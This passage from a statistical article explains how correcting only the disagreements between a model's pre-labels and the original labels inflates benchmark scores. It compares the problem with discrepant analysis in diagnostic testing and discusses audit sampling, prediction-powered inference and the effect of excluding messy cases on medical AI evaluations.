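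The agreed items also have to resemble the disputed ones. In the earlier rib fracture example, both labels were "absent" for 965 of the 970 agreed reports, and most of those reports probably don't mention the ribs. If the builder mixed in a random selection of agreed reports, the expert would soon notice that any report mentioning a rib was likely to be disputed. The builder can instead choose more of the agreed reports that contain words like "rib" or "fracture". The chosen reports are then no longer a simple random sample, so the builder needs to record how likely each one was to be chosen before using them to estimate errors.

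If the form asks about only two of a report's 13 conditions, the expert can guess that those two are in dispute. Asking about all 13 hides this. Adding a few undisputed conditions at random takes less work but hides it only partly.

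## Why correcting only discrepancies favours the model, and how random checks repair it

Once an expert has settled the discrepancies, the builder may use the corrected labels to measure the model's accuracy. The result is too high, because every error the model shares with the original labels still counts as correct. Other models scored on the same labels are marked wrong when they get those items right.

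### Scores before and after correction

In the earlier example with correlated errors, the original labels were wrong on 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no items, the model's labels on 5%, and both on 3%. The table compares the model's labels with the original ones, with the labels after a perfect expert has settled the discrepancies, and with the truth.

| Items | Number | Matches original label | Matches corrected label | Model actually right |
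|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 880 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the original label wrong | 70 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the model label wrong | 20 | No | No | No |
| Both labels wrong | 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Model's score** | **1,000** | **91%** | **98%** | **95%** |

The correction fixes 70 cases wrongly counted as model errors but leaves 30 model errors counted as correct. For yes-or-no labels, the corrected score exceeds the true accuracy by exactly *c*, the share of cases in which the model and the original label are both wrong. The review also cannot lower the model's score, which stays the same when the expert sides with the original label and rises when the expert sides with the model.

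Suppose a rival model is also 95% accurate but makes its mistakes independently. It matches the corrected labels when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 92.3%

The two models are equally good, but the one that did the pre-labelling scores almost six points higher. Even a competing model that made no mistakes would score only 97%, below the model that did the pre-labelling.

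A model closely related to the pre-labelling model gets part of the same advantage. If it also makes 50 errors, and 20 of them are among the 30 shared errors, it scores 96%. Later Gemini models may benefit in this way on MedCalc-Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the new labels.

The original labeller's score is also too high, at 93% on the corrected labels when it was right on only 90% of the items. The five-point difference between it and the model is still correct, so the corrected labels can show which of the two is more accurate overall, but not how accurate either one is.

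The size of the problem depends on how many errors the two labellers share. If their errors were independent, *c* would be 0.5%. The model would then score 95.5%, about one point more than its equally accurate rival.

### Discrepant analysis in laboratory medicine

Medical laboratories faced the same problem when more sensitive tests for infections appeared. The accepted test for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, was to grow the bacteria in a cell culture, which misses some infections. When a new test correctly detected one of these, the result looked like a false positive. By 1984, researchers were using a third test to recheck the samples on which the first two disagreed, and then recalculating the new test's accuracy. This is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

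*Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) examines a study of 324 people at two clinics in China and Taiwan. Culture found 23 infections, and the new test detected 20 of them, a sensitivity of 87.0%. A DNA test was then run on the ten samples with conflicting results. It agreed with the new test on five, which raised the new test's sensitivity to 24 of 26, or 92.3%.

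The DNA test also found two more infections among the 294 samples that were negative on both other tests. Alonzo and Pepe counted a person as infected if either culture or the DNA test was positive, which lowered the sensitivity to 24 of 29, or 82.8%. Part of that drop comes from their definition, which adds back one culture-positive sample that was negative on the DNA test. Without that sample, the sensitivity is 24 of 28, or 85.7%, so the two extra infections alone cancelled the whole gain from the retesting.

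This can happen even when the two tests have nothing in common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected, culture detects 50 of them with no false positives, and the new test is a coin toss in which heads counts as positive. The coin's true sensitivity is 50%. Its sensitivity measured against culture is also 50%, because it lands heads for 25 of the 50 people with a positive culture.

A perfect third test rechecks every disagreement. It finds the 25 infected people for whom the coin landed heads and culture was negative. It does not check the 25 for whom the coin landed tails and culture was negative, because those results agree. The coin's measured sensitivity becomes 50 of 75, or 67%. Its accuracy rises much less, from 50% to 52.5%, because the 25 hidden infections are a small share of the 1,000 people but a quarter of the infected ones. For a rare finding, a few shared errors can distort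 sensitivity badly while hardly changing accuracy.

Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, objected to the method's principle as well as its numbers. He argued that a new test should not help decide the reference results it is judged against, yet in discrepant analysis the test's results determine which samples researchers check again. The same objection applies to selective re-annotation when the builder later uses the resulting labels to score the pre-labelling model.

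According to Alonzo and Pepe, Green and colleagues showed in 1998 that retesting the disagreements sometimes gives less biased figures than relying on culture alone, although the bias can be even larger if the third test makes mistakes. Correction also reduced the bias in the 1,000 items, since the corrected score of 98% is three points too high and the uncorrected 91% was four points too low. With yes-or-no labels and a perfect expert, correction brings the model's score closer to the truth whenever shared errors make up less than a third of the original labeller's errors. But a builder can't tell whether that condition holds without checking some of the agreed items.

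Alonzo and Pepe worried most about a third test that makes the same kind of mistakes as the new one. A second language model that settles the discrepancies could easily share the first model's mistakes, and so could an expert who has seen the first model's label.

Their alternative was a composite reference standard, a fixed rule that combines several tests but leaves out the one under study. In their example, a sample counted as positive if culture or the DNA test was positive, whatever the new test found. A dataset builder can apply the same principle by pre-labelling with one model and scoring a different one. This removes the direct advantage, but some advantage remains if the two models share errors.

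### Regulators and laboratories today

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical tests before companies can sell them, eventually advised against the practice. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) tells companies not to calculate sensitivity or specificity from results changed by discrepant resolution. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate either figure by resolving only the discrepancies, even with the best available third test. To get unbiased estimates, researchers must also check at least some of the samples on which the two tests agree.

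The FDA adds that retesting the discrepancies with either of the two original tests provides no useful information about accuracy. The equivalent for a dataset builder would be to rerun the same model on the disputed items and treat its second answer as the decision.

The agency also writes that resolving the discrepancies can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. That is true of sensitivity and specificity, because nobody knows how many of the agreed samples come from infected people. But resolving the discrepancies does give the difference in overall accuracy, such as the five-point gap between the model and the original labeller. The guidance is not binding and concerns medical tests, but the same arithmetic applies to datasets.

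Laboratories still retest disputed samples, but some now keep the results separate from the main scores. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared a new test for 22 respiratory viruses and bacteria with an established one on 1,482 nasal swabs. An independent laboratory retested the swabs on which the two tests disagreed, without knowing either result. Tai and colleagues described the retest results but did not reclassify any sample. They explain that the third test had examined only disputed swabs, so it could not serve as a reference standard or settle which of the first two tests was wrong. As the FDA recommends, they also report "percent agreement" with the established test rather than sensitivity and specificity. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) handled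 conflicting results from joint fluid in the same way.

### Language models and revised reference labels

Researchers who evaluate language models often review the disagreements too, and some then recalculate the score. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* (Turner, Appaji and colleagues, 2025) reports one such recalculation. GPT-4o extracted brain-scanner settings from 44 published papers, with 18 possible values per paper. Its answers differed from the reference on 35 of the 792 values, for an accuracy of 95.6%. The researchers reviewed those 35, accepted 17 of GPT-4o's answers and calculated a revised accuracy of 97.7%.

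Sixteen of the 17 changes behind this increase were about format. Eight papers described the voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, as "1 mm³ isotropic", meaning 1 mm in every direction. GPT-4o entered 1 mm for each of the three dimensions, while the human annotators copied the phrase. The remaining change concerned a scanner whose magnet strength one paper gave as both 3 and 2.89 tesla, and GPT-4o chose the more precise figure. If Turner and colleagues had settled the voxel format before comparing the answers, GPT-4o would have started at 97.6%. They offer the revised figure only for readers who prefer these choices to the original scheme.

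The final review covered only the disagreements, so it could not find errors among the 757 matching values. There are probably few such errors, because people had already checked some of the reference values up to five times.

One disagreement shows how a shared error might arise. A paper gave one setting as 7 degrees, but the software that converted it to plain text turned "7°" into "70", and GPT-4o reported 70. The annotators had read the original PDF, so their answer differed. If they had worked from the same converted text, both answers might have been 70, and GPT-4o's error would have been counted as correct.

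In another task, GPT-4o identified the types of scan used in 25 papers. Its first answers were wrong for nine papers, so Turner and colleagues asked it to summarise each of those before answering again, and its overall accuracy rose from 84.0% to 97.3%. Retrying only the failures can't lower a score either. But they also tried the summary step on papers that GPT-4o had labelled correctly, and its answers did not change, which makes the improvement much more convincing.

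In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) reviewed disagreements without changing the scores. A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist each labelled the same 100 clinic notes for 17 kinds of symptom or sign. They agreed on 1,535 of the 1,700 labels, and the neurologist settled the other 165. GPT-5.2 was not used to produce these reference labels. Against them, its precision averaged 0.734 and its sensitivity 0.921.

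Hier and colleagues then reviewed the findings that GPT-5.2 had marked as present and the reference labels as absent. Some were clear model errors, such as treating a resolved symptom as current. Others rested on evidence in the notes that the human annotators had apparently missed. The researchers did not review the findings that GPT-5.2 seemed to have missed, because the model had quoted no evidence for them to check. They left the reference labels and the scores unchanged. Changing the labels after this one-sided review could only have improved the model's score.

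In that study, the bias favours the two human annotators. They produced the reference labels by settling only their own disagreements, so when both missed a finding that GPT-5.2 caught, the model is marked wrong and both of them are marked right. The student matches 1,607 of the 1,700 final labels (94.5%), and the neurologist, who also decided the disputes, matches 1,628 (95.8%). Hier and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 came close to human performance, and it may have come closer than they measured.

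The bias can be larger when people correct the model's output with no other label to compare it with. The systematic review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) found this approach in a study that evaluated language models on extracting cognitive test scores from clinical notes. The study used human-corrected ChatGPT answers as its reference labels, which the review lists as "reference-standard contamination". Any ChatGPT mistake that the correctors missed was counted as a correct answer.

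### Systems trained on the same labels

A language model's labelling errors can also raise the test score of a diagnostic system that reads scans, even though the language model reads only reports. A system trained on that model's labels may have learned some of the same mistakes. For example, a system trained on labels that mark every small lymph node as diseased will seem correct on a test set with the same error.

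Chavoshi and colleagues calculated how much such overlap could matter. In one of their settings, 10% of patients have a disease, and a diagnostic system has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The language model that supplies the reference labels has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The diagnostic system's measured sensitivity is 63% if the two systems' mistakes overlap as little as possible, about 65% if their mistakes are independent, and 100% if they overlap as much as possible.

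Chavoshi and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulated trials for each setting, in which the diagnostic system usually scored lower than it should have. But the simulations assumed that the system's mistakes were independent of the language model's. That is reasonable for a system developed elsewhere, but not for one trained on labels from the same language model, because shared mistakes could make its score too high.

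In the calculations for rare findings, raising the language model's specificity from 90% to 100% narrowed the range of possible sensitivity scores about four times as much as raising its sensitivity by the same amount. Anyone building labels for testing should therefore prioritise preventing false positives. Goel and colleagues took the opposite approach to drafts that experts would correct.

### Checking a sample from every group

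Experts have to check some of the agreed items to remove the bias. Kristen Meier of the FDA suggested this for laboratory tests in 1998, and Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) worked out the calculation in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*. The two tests divide the samples into four cells: both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, and both negative. Researchers retest a random subset of each cell and scale the results up to the size of the cell.

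In their invented example, there are 3,000 samples, and a perfect third test examines 200 from each cell.

| Result | Samples | Retested | Infected among those retested | Estimated infected in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 1,800 | 200 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| Only the accepted test positive | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Both tests negative | 400 | 200 | 30 | 60 |

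The new test has an apparent sensitivity of 90% against the accepted test (1,800 out of 2,000). The retests imply that 2,040 people are infected and that the new test is positive for 1,950 of them, an estimated sensitivity of 95.6%. Resolving only the discrepancies would have given 98.6%.

The estimate has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that retesting samples at random, without first sorting them into cells, would need about 1,450 tests for the same precision, compared with the 800 used here.

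Researchers could estimate sensitivity more precisely with the same 800 tests by retesting fewer of the samples that both tests called positive and more of those that both called negative. Most of the remaining uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the samples that both tests called negative, where each infection found represents two missed ones.

Some statisticians try to avoid the extra tests by using latent class analysis, which estimates each test's error rate from the pattern of agreement between several tests. The early versions assume that the tests make mistakes independently, which Hawkins and colleagues consider highly questionable in most cases. Later versions allow for shared errors, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different estimates. The 9% discrepancy rate in the earlier example was ambiguous in the same way.

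### Adding 100 agreed items

The same method works for the 1,000 items. The expert has settled all 90 discrepancies and found 20 model errors. Suppose the expert also labels a random 100 of the 910 agreed items in blind review and finds three shared errors. Each of the 100 represents 9.1 agreed items.

| Group | Items | Labelled by the expert | Model errors found | Each counts as | Estimated model errors |
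|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies | 90 | 90 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Agreed items | 910 | 100 | 3 | 9.1 | 27 |

The estimate is 47 errors in 1,000 items, or 95.3% accuracy, close to the true 95%. Without the weights, the model's apparent accuracy would be 88% (23 errors in 190 items), because the labels disagreed on half of the items the expert read.

At 40 seconds an item, the expert spends just over two hours on the 190 items, only about an hour more than on the discrepancies alone. But three errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 90% to 97%. If the expert checked 300 agreed items and found ten errors, the interval would narrow to between 92.5% and 96.3%, and the work would take a little over four hours.

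The builder can use the same expert labels to score another model fairly by running it on the 190 items, counting its errors in each group and applying the same weights. Scoring it on the released dataset would be unfair, even after the builder corrected the three errors found in the audit sample, because about 27 others would remain and would still favour the pre-labelling model.

If the builder chose some agreed items more often than others, the weights have to reflect that. For example, 110 of the 910 agreed items might contain a word related to the finding, and the expert might label 50 of those and 50 of the other 800. Each labelled item then counts as 2.2 items in the first group and 16 in the second. Five errors in the first group and one in the second would again give an estimate of 27, but more than half of that total would come from a single item, so it is risky to check very few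 items from a large group.

Experts also make mistakes, which can substantially distort the estimate when shared errors are rare. An expert who wrongly overturns 1% of correct labels would add about nine false errors to the estimate, compared with 30 real ones. Asking a second expert to confirm only the overturned labels would repeat the original problem, because nobody would recheck the wrong labels that the first expert accepted. It is better for two experts to label the whole audit sample independently and discuss their differences.

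Some dataset builders have run such checks. At the error rate that the DermArtifactDB reviewers found among agreed decisions in ISIC-2019, shared errors would add about 2.6 percentage points to either labeller's apparent accuracy in that collection. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* (2026), which tested language models on Japanese case reports, rechecked a random 200 of its test cases and found that eight (4%) needed at least one label corrected, usually because an important phrase was missing or the marked passage began or ended in the wrong place. The share across all test cases could plausibly be from 2% to 8%.

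### When the expert finds no errors

An audit sample without any errors does not mean that the remaining items have none. If a share *p* of the agreed items is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the errors is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−np</sup>

This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If *n* checks find no errors, the upper 95% limit for the error rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

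After 100 checks without an error, up to 3% of the agreed items could still be wrong, or about 27 of the 910. The expert would need 300 checks without an error to lower that limit to 1%. In Turner and colleagues' study, up to about 23 of the 757 matching values could still be wrong after 100 such checks, which is more than the 18 disagreements that remained after their review.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, the blinded reviewer found no missed diagnoses among the 249 randomly sampled texts that the model had labelled negative. The rule therefore gives an upper limit of about 1.2%, so as many as 120 diagnoses could be missing from 10,000 such texts. The rule is a poor approximation for very small samples. A physician agreed with all seven of the MedCalc-Bench labels that the model had flagged as errors. The rule gives an upper limit of 43% here, while the exact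 figure is 35%. Both limits are too high for seven checks to prove much.

The *n* in the formula has to be the number of independent checks. If an expert finds no errors in the 1,300 labels of 100 reports, the builder should divide 3 by the safer figure of 100, not 1,300, and report the result as the limit for the share of reports with at least one error. Errors tend to cluster in the same reports, so these labels provide less information than 1,300 labels from separate reports. The builder should also calculate the limit separately for each important finding. A hundred random reports may include only one or two rib fractures, and correct labels on the other 98 or 99 provide no evidence about how often both labellers miss a fracture.

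### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many model labels with a small random sample of expert labels. Researchers can use it to estimate an average, such as the share of reports that mention a finding:

estimate = average model label on all items + average of (expert label − model label) on the random sample

Suppose a model marks pleural effusion as present in 12% of 10,000 reports. An expert labels a random 500 of them and finds 15 effusions that the model missed and five that it wrongly marked as present. This adds a net ten effusions per 500 reports, or two percentage points, which raises the estimate to 14%. The margin of error is about 1.9 points, compared with about 3.0 points using the 500 expert labels alone. Without the model's labels, the expert would have to label more than 1,300 reports to reach the same precision.

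The model is usually right, so its label matches the expert's on most reports, and a small sample is enough to measure the correction. A poor model would not bias the estimate, but its labels would add little or no information to the expert's.

The calculation for the audit sample has the same form. It starts from the 98% score, obtained by counting every agreed label as correct, and subtracts the errors that the expert found in the random sample: 98% − 0.91 × 3% = 95.3%. Both methods need a random sample. If the 500 expert labels in the effusion example came only from discrepancies, the builder would apply the model's error rate on disputed reports to all 10,000 reports, and the correction could be far too large.

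## Discarding messy cases: what is lost and how it changes the scores

An audit sample of agreed items measures errors only in the items the builder kept. Many builders remove items that look too unclear to settle, so the published scores exclude them. The effect on the scores depends on how many items they remove and how well each model would have done on them.

### Exclusion rules in use

Recent medical datasets use at least five kinds of exclusion rule:

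- A cap on discrepancies. Jiang and colleagues dropped any report with more than five discrepancies among CLEAR's 13 conditions.
- No majority among model runs. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, Ye and colleagues deferred 160 of 1,047 items because five runs of one model did not agree closely enough.
- Failed or blocked output. Microsoft's content filter blocked 12 of the CT-RATE reports. Rashid, White and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, compared ten models on forum posts and left out refusals and any answer that their software could not read as positive, neutral or negative.
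- A model-consistency filter. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, dropped 1,600 of 14,982 candidate items because language models did not support the physicians' corrections.
- No expert consensus. *DDx-TRACE* (2026), a test of diagnosis from brain and spine scans, left 20 of its 211 cases out of the experiments because they stayed contradictory even after a senior physician's review. Rashid and colleagues did not score 10 of 210 posts to which three experts had given three different labels.

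The model-consistency filter is the most questionable of these. MedPRMBench tests whether a model can find the faulty steps in a chain of medical reasoning. Physicians reviewed every candidate and could correct its labels, but Zheng and colleagues accepted a correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. A correction can fail this vote because the physician was wrong, or because the physician noticed something the models missed. The filter removes items of the second kind, which a test of language models needs.

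Some of the physicians' corrections were probably wrong. In a blinded subset of 1,000 candidates, another physician labelled the steps independently, and the two sets of labels agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. A third physician could have separated the wrong corrections from the right ones better than a vote of models. Zheng and colleagues publish the first annotations, the later corrections, the model votes and the reasons for filtering, so other researchers can apply a different filtering rule.

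Excluding unreadable answers can inflate a model's accuracy. If a model gives readable answers to 90 of 100 questions and gets 81 right, it scores 90% when the other ten are excluded and 81% when they count as errors. Exclusion probably didn't affect the scores in the forum study, because all ten published accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of the full 150 test posts.

### Why a cap selects confused reports

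Suppose that each of a report's 13 labels has a 5% chance of a discrepancy, independently of the others. The chance that a report has more than five is

P(6 or more) = Σ<sub>k=6…13</sub> C(13, k) × 0.05<sup>k</sup> × 0.95<sup>13−k</sup> ≈ 0.00002

That is about two reports in 100,000. Among the 630 reports that CLEAR had left before its last removals, the expected number is about 0.01. If a report exceeds the cap, something has almost certainly affected many of its labels at once.

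A small group of confused reports can greatly increase the number that exceed the cap. Suppose that 5% of reports have a 40% chance of a discrepancy on each label, while the others have a 3% chance. The overall discrepancy rate is still about 5%, but about 2,100 reports in 100,000 now exceed the cap, nearly all of them from the confused group. The cap still misses 57% of that group because they have five discrepancies or fewer.

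So a cap is a fairly specific way to find clustered problems, but it misses some. The count alone doesn't show the cause, since even a plain report like the earlier "Lungs are clear" example can exceed the cap.

### What makes a case messy

The same exclusion rule can remove items with very different problems, which need different treatment:

| Cause | Example | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
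| Defective input | A score needs an albumin value that the note doesn't contain | Mark as unanswerable, or remove once an expert confirms the defect |
| Real ambiguity | A hedged sentence supports both "uncertain" and "present" | Keep more than one answer |
| Hard but answerable | The reader has to compare a measurement with a size limit | Have an expert label it, and keep it |
| Failing model or instructions | A content filter blocks an ordinary report | Run another model, or send the report to an expert |

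Rashid and colleagues give an example of real ambiguity. In one post, a pregnant woman celebrated a reassuring glucose test but was distressed about her weight and felt an urgent need to lose it after the birth. One expert labelled the post positive and the other negative. A more careful reading would not settle the disagreement, because the post expressed both feelings and the form allowed only one label.

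Statisticians who study medical tests make similar distinctions. The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls a result missing if nobody recorded one, uninterpretable if the test was done but the image was too poor to read, and intermediate if it lies between clearly positive and clearly negative. It describes a proposal to treat intermediate results as valid, since they still contain information about the patient. By the same reasoning, "cannot exclude early pneumonia" is informative, and a builder who discards it along with blank or garbled reports loses information that a doctor would use.

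The builder can't use the pattern of labels to tell these causes apart. A hard report and a defective one can both produce six discrepancies or five different model answers, so an expert has to read at least some of the dropped items.

### How exclusion changes accuracy and rankings

If an exclusion rule removes a share *d* of the items,

full accuracy = (1 − d) × accuracy on kept items + d × accuracy on dropped items

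Suppose that a rule removes 100 of 1,000 reports, so that *d* is 10%, and that two models would perform as follows:

| | 900 kept reports | 100 dropped reports | All 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Second model | 94% | 80% | 92.6% |

The first model leads by one point on the published test and trails by 1.1 points on the full set.

This pattern is especially likely if the first model did the pre-labelling. A cap on discrepancies removes reports where that model's labels conflicted with the original ones, including many that it got wrong. Some of the second model's mistakes are on other reports, which stay in the test. A rule that removes items where repeated runs of one model disagree favours that model in the same way.

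Usually nobody knows the accuracy on the dropped items. It must lie between 0% and 100%, so the first model's full accuracy lies between 85.5% and 95.5%, and the second model's between 84.6% and 94.6%. The width of the range equals *d*, however good the model is. On MedCalc-Bench, for example, a model that scores 85% on the 887 settled items could score from 72% to 87% on all 1,047.

If *d* is the share of items dropped, the ranking of two models reverses when the second model's lead on the dropped items is more than (1 − *d*)/*d* times the first model's lead on the kept ones. When *d* is 10%, a nine-point lead on the dropped items cancels a one-point lead on the kept ones. When *d* is 2%, it takes a 49-point lead, which is unlikely between two good models. A lead of more than *d*/(1 − *d*) on the kept items can't be reversed. *DDx-TRACE* scored 191 cases and left out 20, so its threshold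 is 10.5 points on any measure that averages over cases and runs from 0 to 100%.

The formula applies only to items that have a right answer. If experts read the 100 dropped reports and found that 20 were defective, those 20 would not belong in the full set. The full set would then have 980 reports, and *d* would fall to 80/980, or 8.2%.

### Scores on the disputed cases

Few medical studies report how models do on both kept and excluded items. The numbers that Rashid and colleagues published make a close comparison possible, because they scored many posts that a stricter builder would have dropped. Two experts first labelled each post alone and agreed on only 124 of 210 (59%). A third expert broke most of the ties. The models therefore have scores both on posts where the first two experts agreed and on posts where they did not:

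| Test | Model | All posts | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 150 posts | Gemini-3-Flash | 65% | 74% (64 of 87) | 54% (34 of 63) |
| Later test, 106 posts | Gemini-3-Flash | 68% | 78% (53 of 68) | 50% (19 of 38) |
| Later test, 106 posts | GPT-OSS | 71% | 81% (55 of 68) | 53% (20 of 38) |

If Rashid and colleagues had kept only the posts on which the experts agreed, the scores would have risen by 8 to 10 points. The two models would still have ranked in the same order on the later test, since both lost about the same number of points on the disputed posts.

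Part of the drop comes from the reference labels. On a disputed post, the reference label is the view of two experts against one, so a model can be marked wrong for agreeing with a competent reader. Even the two experts' first labels matched the final ones on only 76.5% and 82.5% of the posts. The lower scores on disputed posts reflect both uncertainty about the answer and weakness in the models, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two.

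Only 10 posts were excluded, while another 76 that also divided the first two experts stayed in the set with a single label. With three labellers and three categories, a "no consensus" rule removes only the most extreme disagreements.

Harder items lowered scores much less in MedPRMBench. Zheng and colleagues separately scored a hard subset of 700 items, choosing cases in which the faulty reasoning still reached its original answer and the errors were mild. Eight of nine leading models scored lower on this subset than on the whole test, but the average drop was only 1.5 points, and the largest, for Gemini-3.1-Pro, was 3.5 points. If the subset is part of the 6,500 test items, leaving it out would have raised the average score by about 0.2 points.

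The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of difficulty. Zheng and colleagues defined difficulty by features of the error, and physicians had reviewed the labels. The forum posts were difficult because people could not agree on an answer. Most exclusion rules remove cases of disagreement like these, so the larger drop is probably the better guide to how much lower scores would be on the excluded cases, although sentiment in forum posts is more subjective than most medical labels.

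### Evidence from diagnostic tests

Medical tests also look better when a study includes only clear cases, an effect known as spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains how it arises when researchers recruit patients and healthy controls separately. The patients tend to be the most severely ill, which raises sensitivity, and the controls tend to be the healthiest people available, which raises specificity.

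Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies to measure such effects. They found that studies with separately recruited controls overestimated performance about threefold. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the exercise with 487 other studies. They measured performance with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

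diagnostic odds ratio = sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) × specificity / (1 − specificity)

In studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, this ratio was 4.9 times as high as in studies that recruited everyone together. For a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the ratio is 16. Multiplying it by 4.9 would make both appear to be about 90%. But only five studies used this design, and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the figure is weak evidence on its own.

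The comparison closest to an exclusion rule, however, showed no clear sign that excluding difficult patients had made the tests look better. Rutjes and colleagues identified 85 studies that had used extra criteria to keep out patients with features likely to cause a false result. The odds ratios in these studies were 0.9 times those in the other studies (95% CI 0.6–1.3). But the studies differed in many other ways, and Rutjes and colleagues warn that a design feature can matter in one study even if it has no average effect across many.

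A recent review of AI systems for hip scans also does not show the expected effect. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pooled eight studies with healthy controls and four whose controls had other diseases. The supposedly harder comparison, with sick controls, gave higher sensitivity (95% versus 89%) and specificity (96% versus 93%). This shows how easily other differences between studies can hide spectrum bias, but 12 studies of different systems are too few to prove that sick controls are easier to tell apart from patients with osteonecrosis.

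Comparing two analyses of the same patients avoids that difficulty. In a Berlin dissertation, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, Schütz (2013) did this for CT scans of the heart's arteries. Some scans are too poor to evaluate, and studies varied greatly in how they handled them. The published data from 26 studies with 2,298 patients allowed both calculations. Pooled sensitivity was 98.2% without the unreadable scans and 92.7% with them. Including them therefore roughly quadrupled the share of diseased patients whom the test failed to identify, from 1.8% to 7.3%.

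*A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness* of such scans found the same variety of methods. Some studies counted equivocal results as positive, some as false positives, and some left them out. The reviewers considered exclusion the worst option because it can bias results in favour of the test. More recently, *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2025) warned that excluding hard-to-diagnose patients can make a test look more accurate than it is in practice.

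An "intention to diagnose" analysis keeps inconclusive results in the calculation. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (2026) applied this method to ChatGPT, which classified 300 growths near the uterus as benign or malignant. Its main analysis counts an inconclusive answer as a false negative if the growth was malignant and as a false positive if it was benign. A second analysis leaves the inconclusive answers out, so readers can see how much the exclusions change the results.

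Counting every inconclusive result as an error gives the lower end of the range from the accuracy formula. This rule is harsh because a doctor who receives an unreadable scan or an inconclusive answer can order another test. It suits failures of the system being tested better than failures of the reference label. If the experts can't settle a case, marking every model wrong on it would only lower all the scores by the same amount.

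### The case for removing broken items

Keeping every case also distorts the scores, because models that reason correctly lose points on broken items. With enough such items, a gap between two good models may depend on which one happens to repeat the errors in the labels.

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured how common defective questions are among the hardest ones. They ran 12 models on 23,250 questions about images from 18 public tests. No model ever answered 695 of these correctly. A manual check confirmed that 27.8% of the 695, or about 193, were defective. Some had wrong reference answers, some were ambiguous, and some had a scoring program that could not recognise a correct answer in a different format.

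This result supports removing broken items, but not every item that all the models fail. Dropping all 695 would also discard about 502 questions with no confirmed defect, many of which are probably just hard. These questions could distinguish a better model from the others. Only two of the 18 tests are medical, so the proportions could differ for clinical data.

Yuan and colleagues used suspicious patterns to decide which questions to review. They first removed questions that models could answer without the image and questions that nearly every model got right, which left 8,831. Five rules then flagged 5,477 of these. One rule, similar to the one that deferred items in MedCalc-Bench, flagged questions on which no answer received at least half of the models' votes. Five other models judged each flagged question, and human experts checked those that at least three of these models marked as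 faulty, confirming 1,569 defects.

If Yuan and colleagues had deleted every question the rules flagged, they would have lost another 3,908. But the human experts reviewed only questions the models had judged faulty, so a defect that most of the models missed stayed in. In the second round, each model also received all five first-round verdicts, which may have anchored its decision.

Even so, 1,569 of the 8,831 questions is 18%, enough to make the test seriously misleading. The share of confirmed defects in the original collection was only about 7%, because it also contained thousands of easy questions. Selecting hard questions raises the share of broken ones, so builders who do this need to check them more carefully. Zheng and colleagues also selected for difficulty, keeping only questions that GPT-4o-mini got wrong in at least half of eight attempts, including those it never got right.

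Removing many items can leave a ranking almost unchanged. Yuan and colleagues ended with 7,262 questions, less than a third of the original number, and the order of 27 models stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order). But the models differed widely, with average scores from 25% to 67% on the final set. Even with a correlation that high, two adjacent models could still swap places, which matters because people often use a test to choose between models that rank close together.

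### Test sets and training sets

Excluding cases from a training set does a different kind of harm, because the system may never learn to handle cases like them. Researchers can discover this weakness as long as the test set still contains such cases. If the same rule removed them from the test set too, the weakness stays hidden until clinicians use the system on such cases.

Zheng and colleagues tested how leaving one kind of example out of training affects a model. They trained a small model to find faulty reasoning steps, then trained it again without the items that contained a missed safety check, such as an overlooked allergy. For comparison, they removed the same number of similar items at random. The model that kept the safety items found 20.2 percentage points more of the safety errors, but its overall score was only 0.57 points higher, so the total barely reflected the difference.

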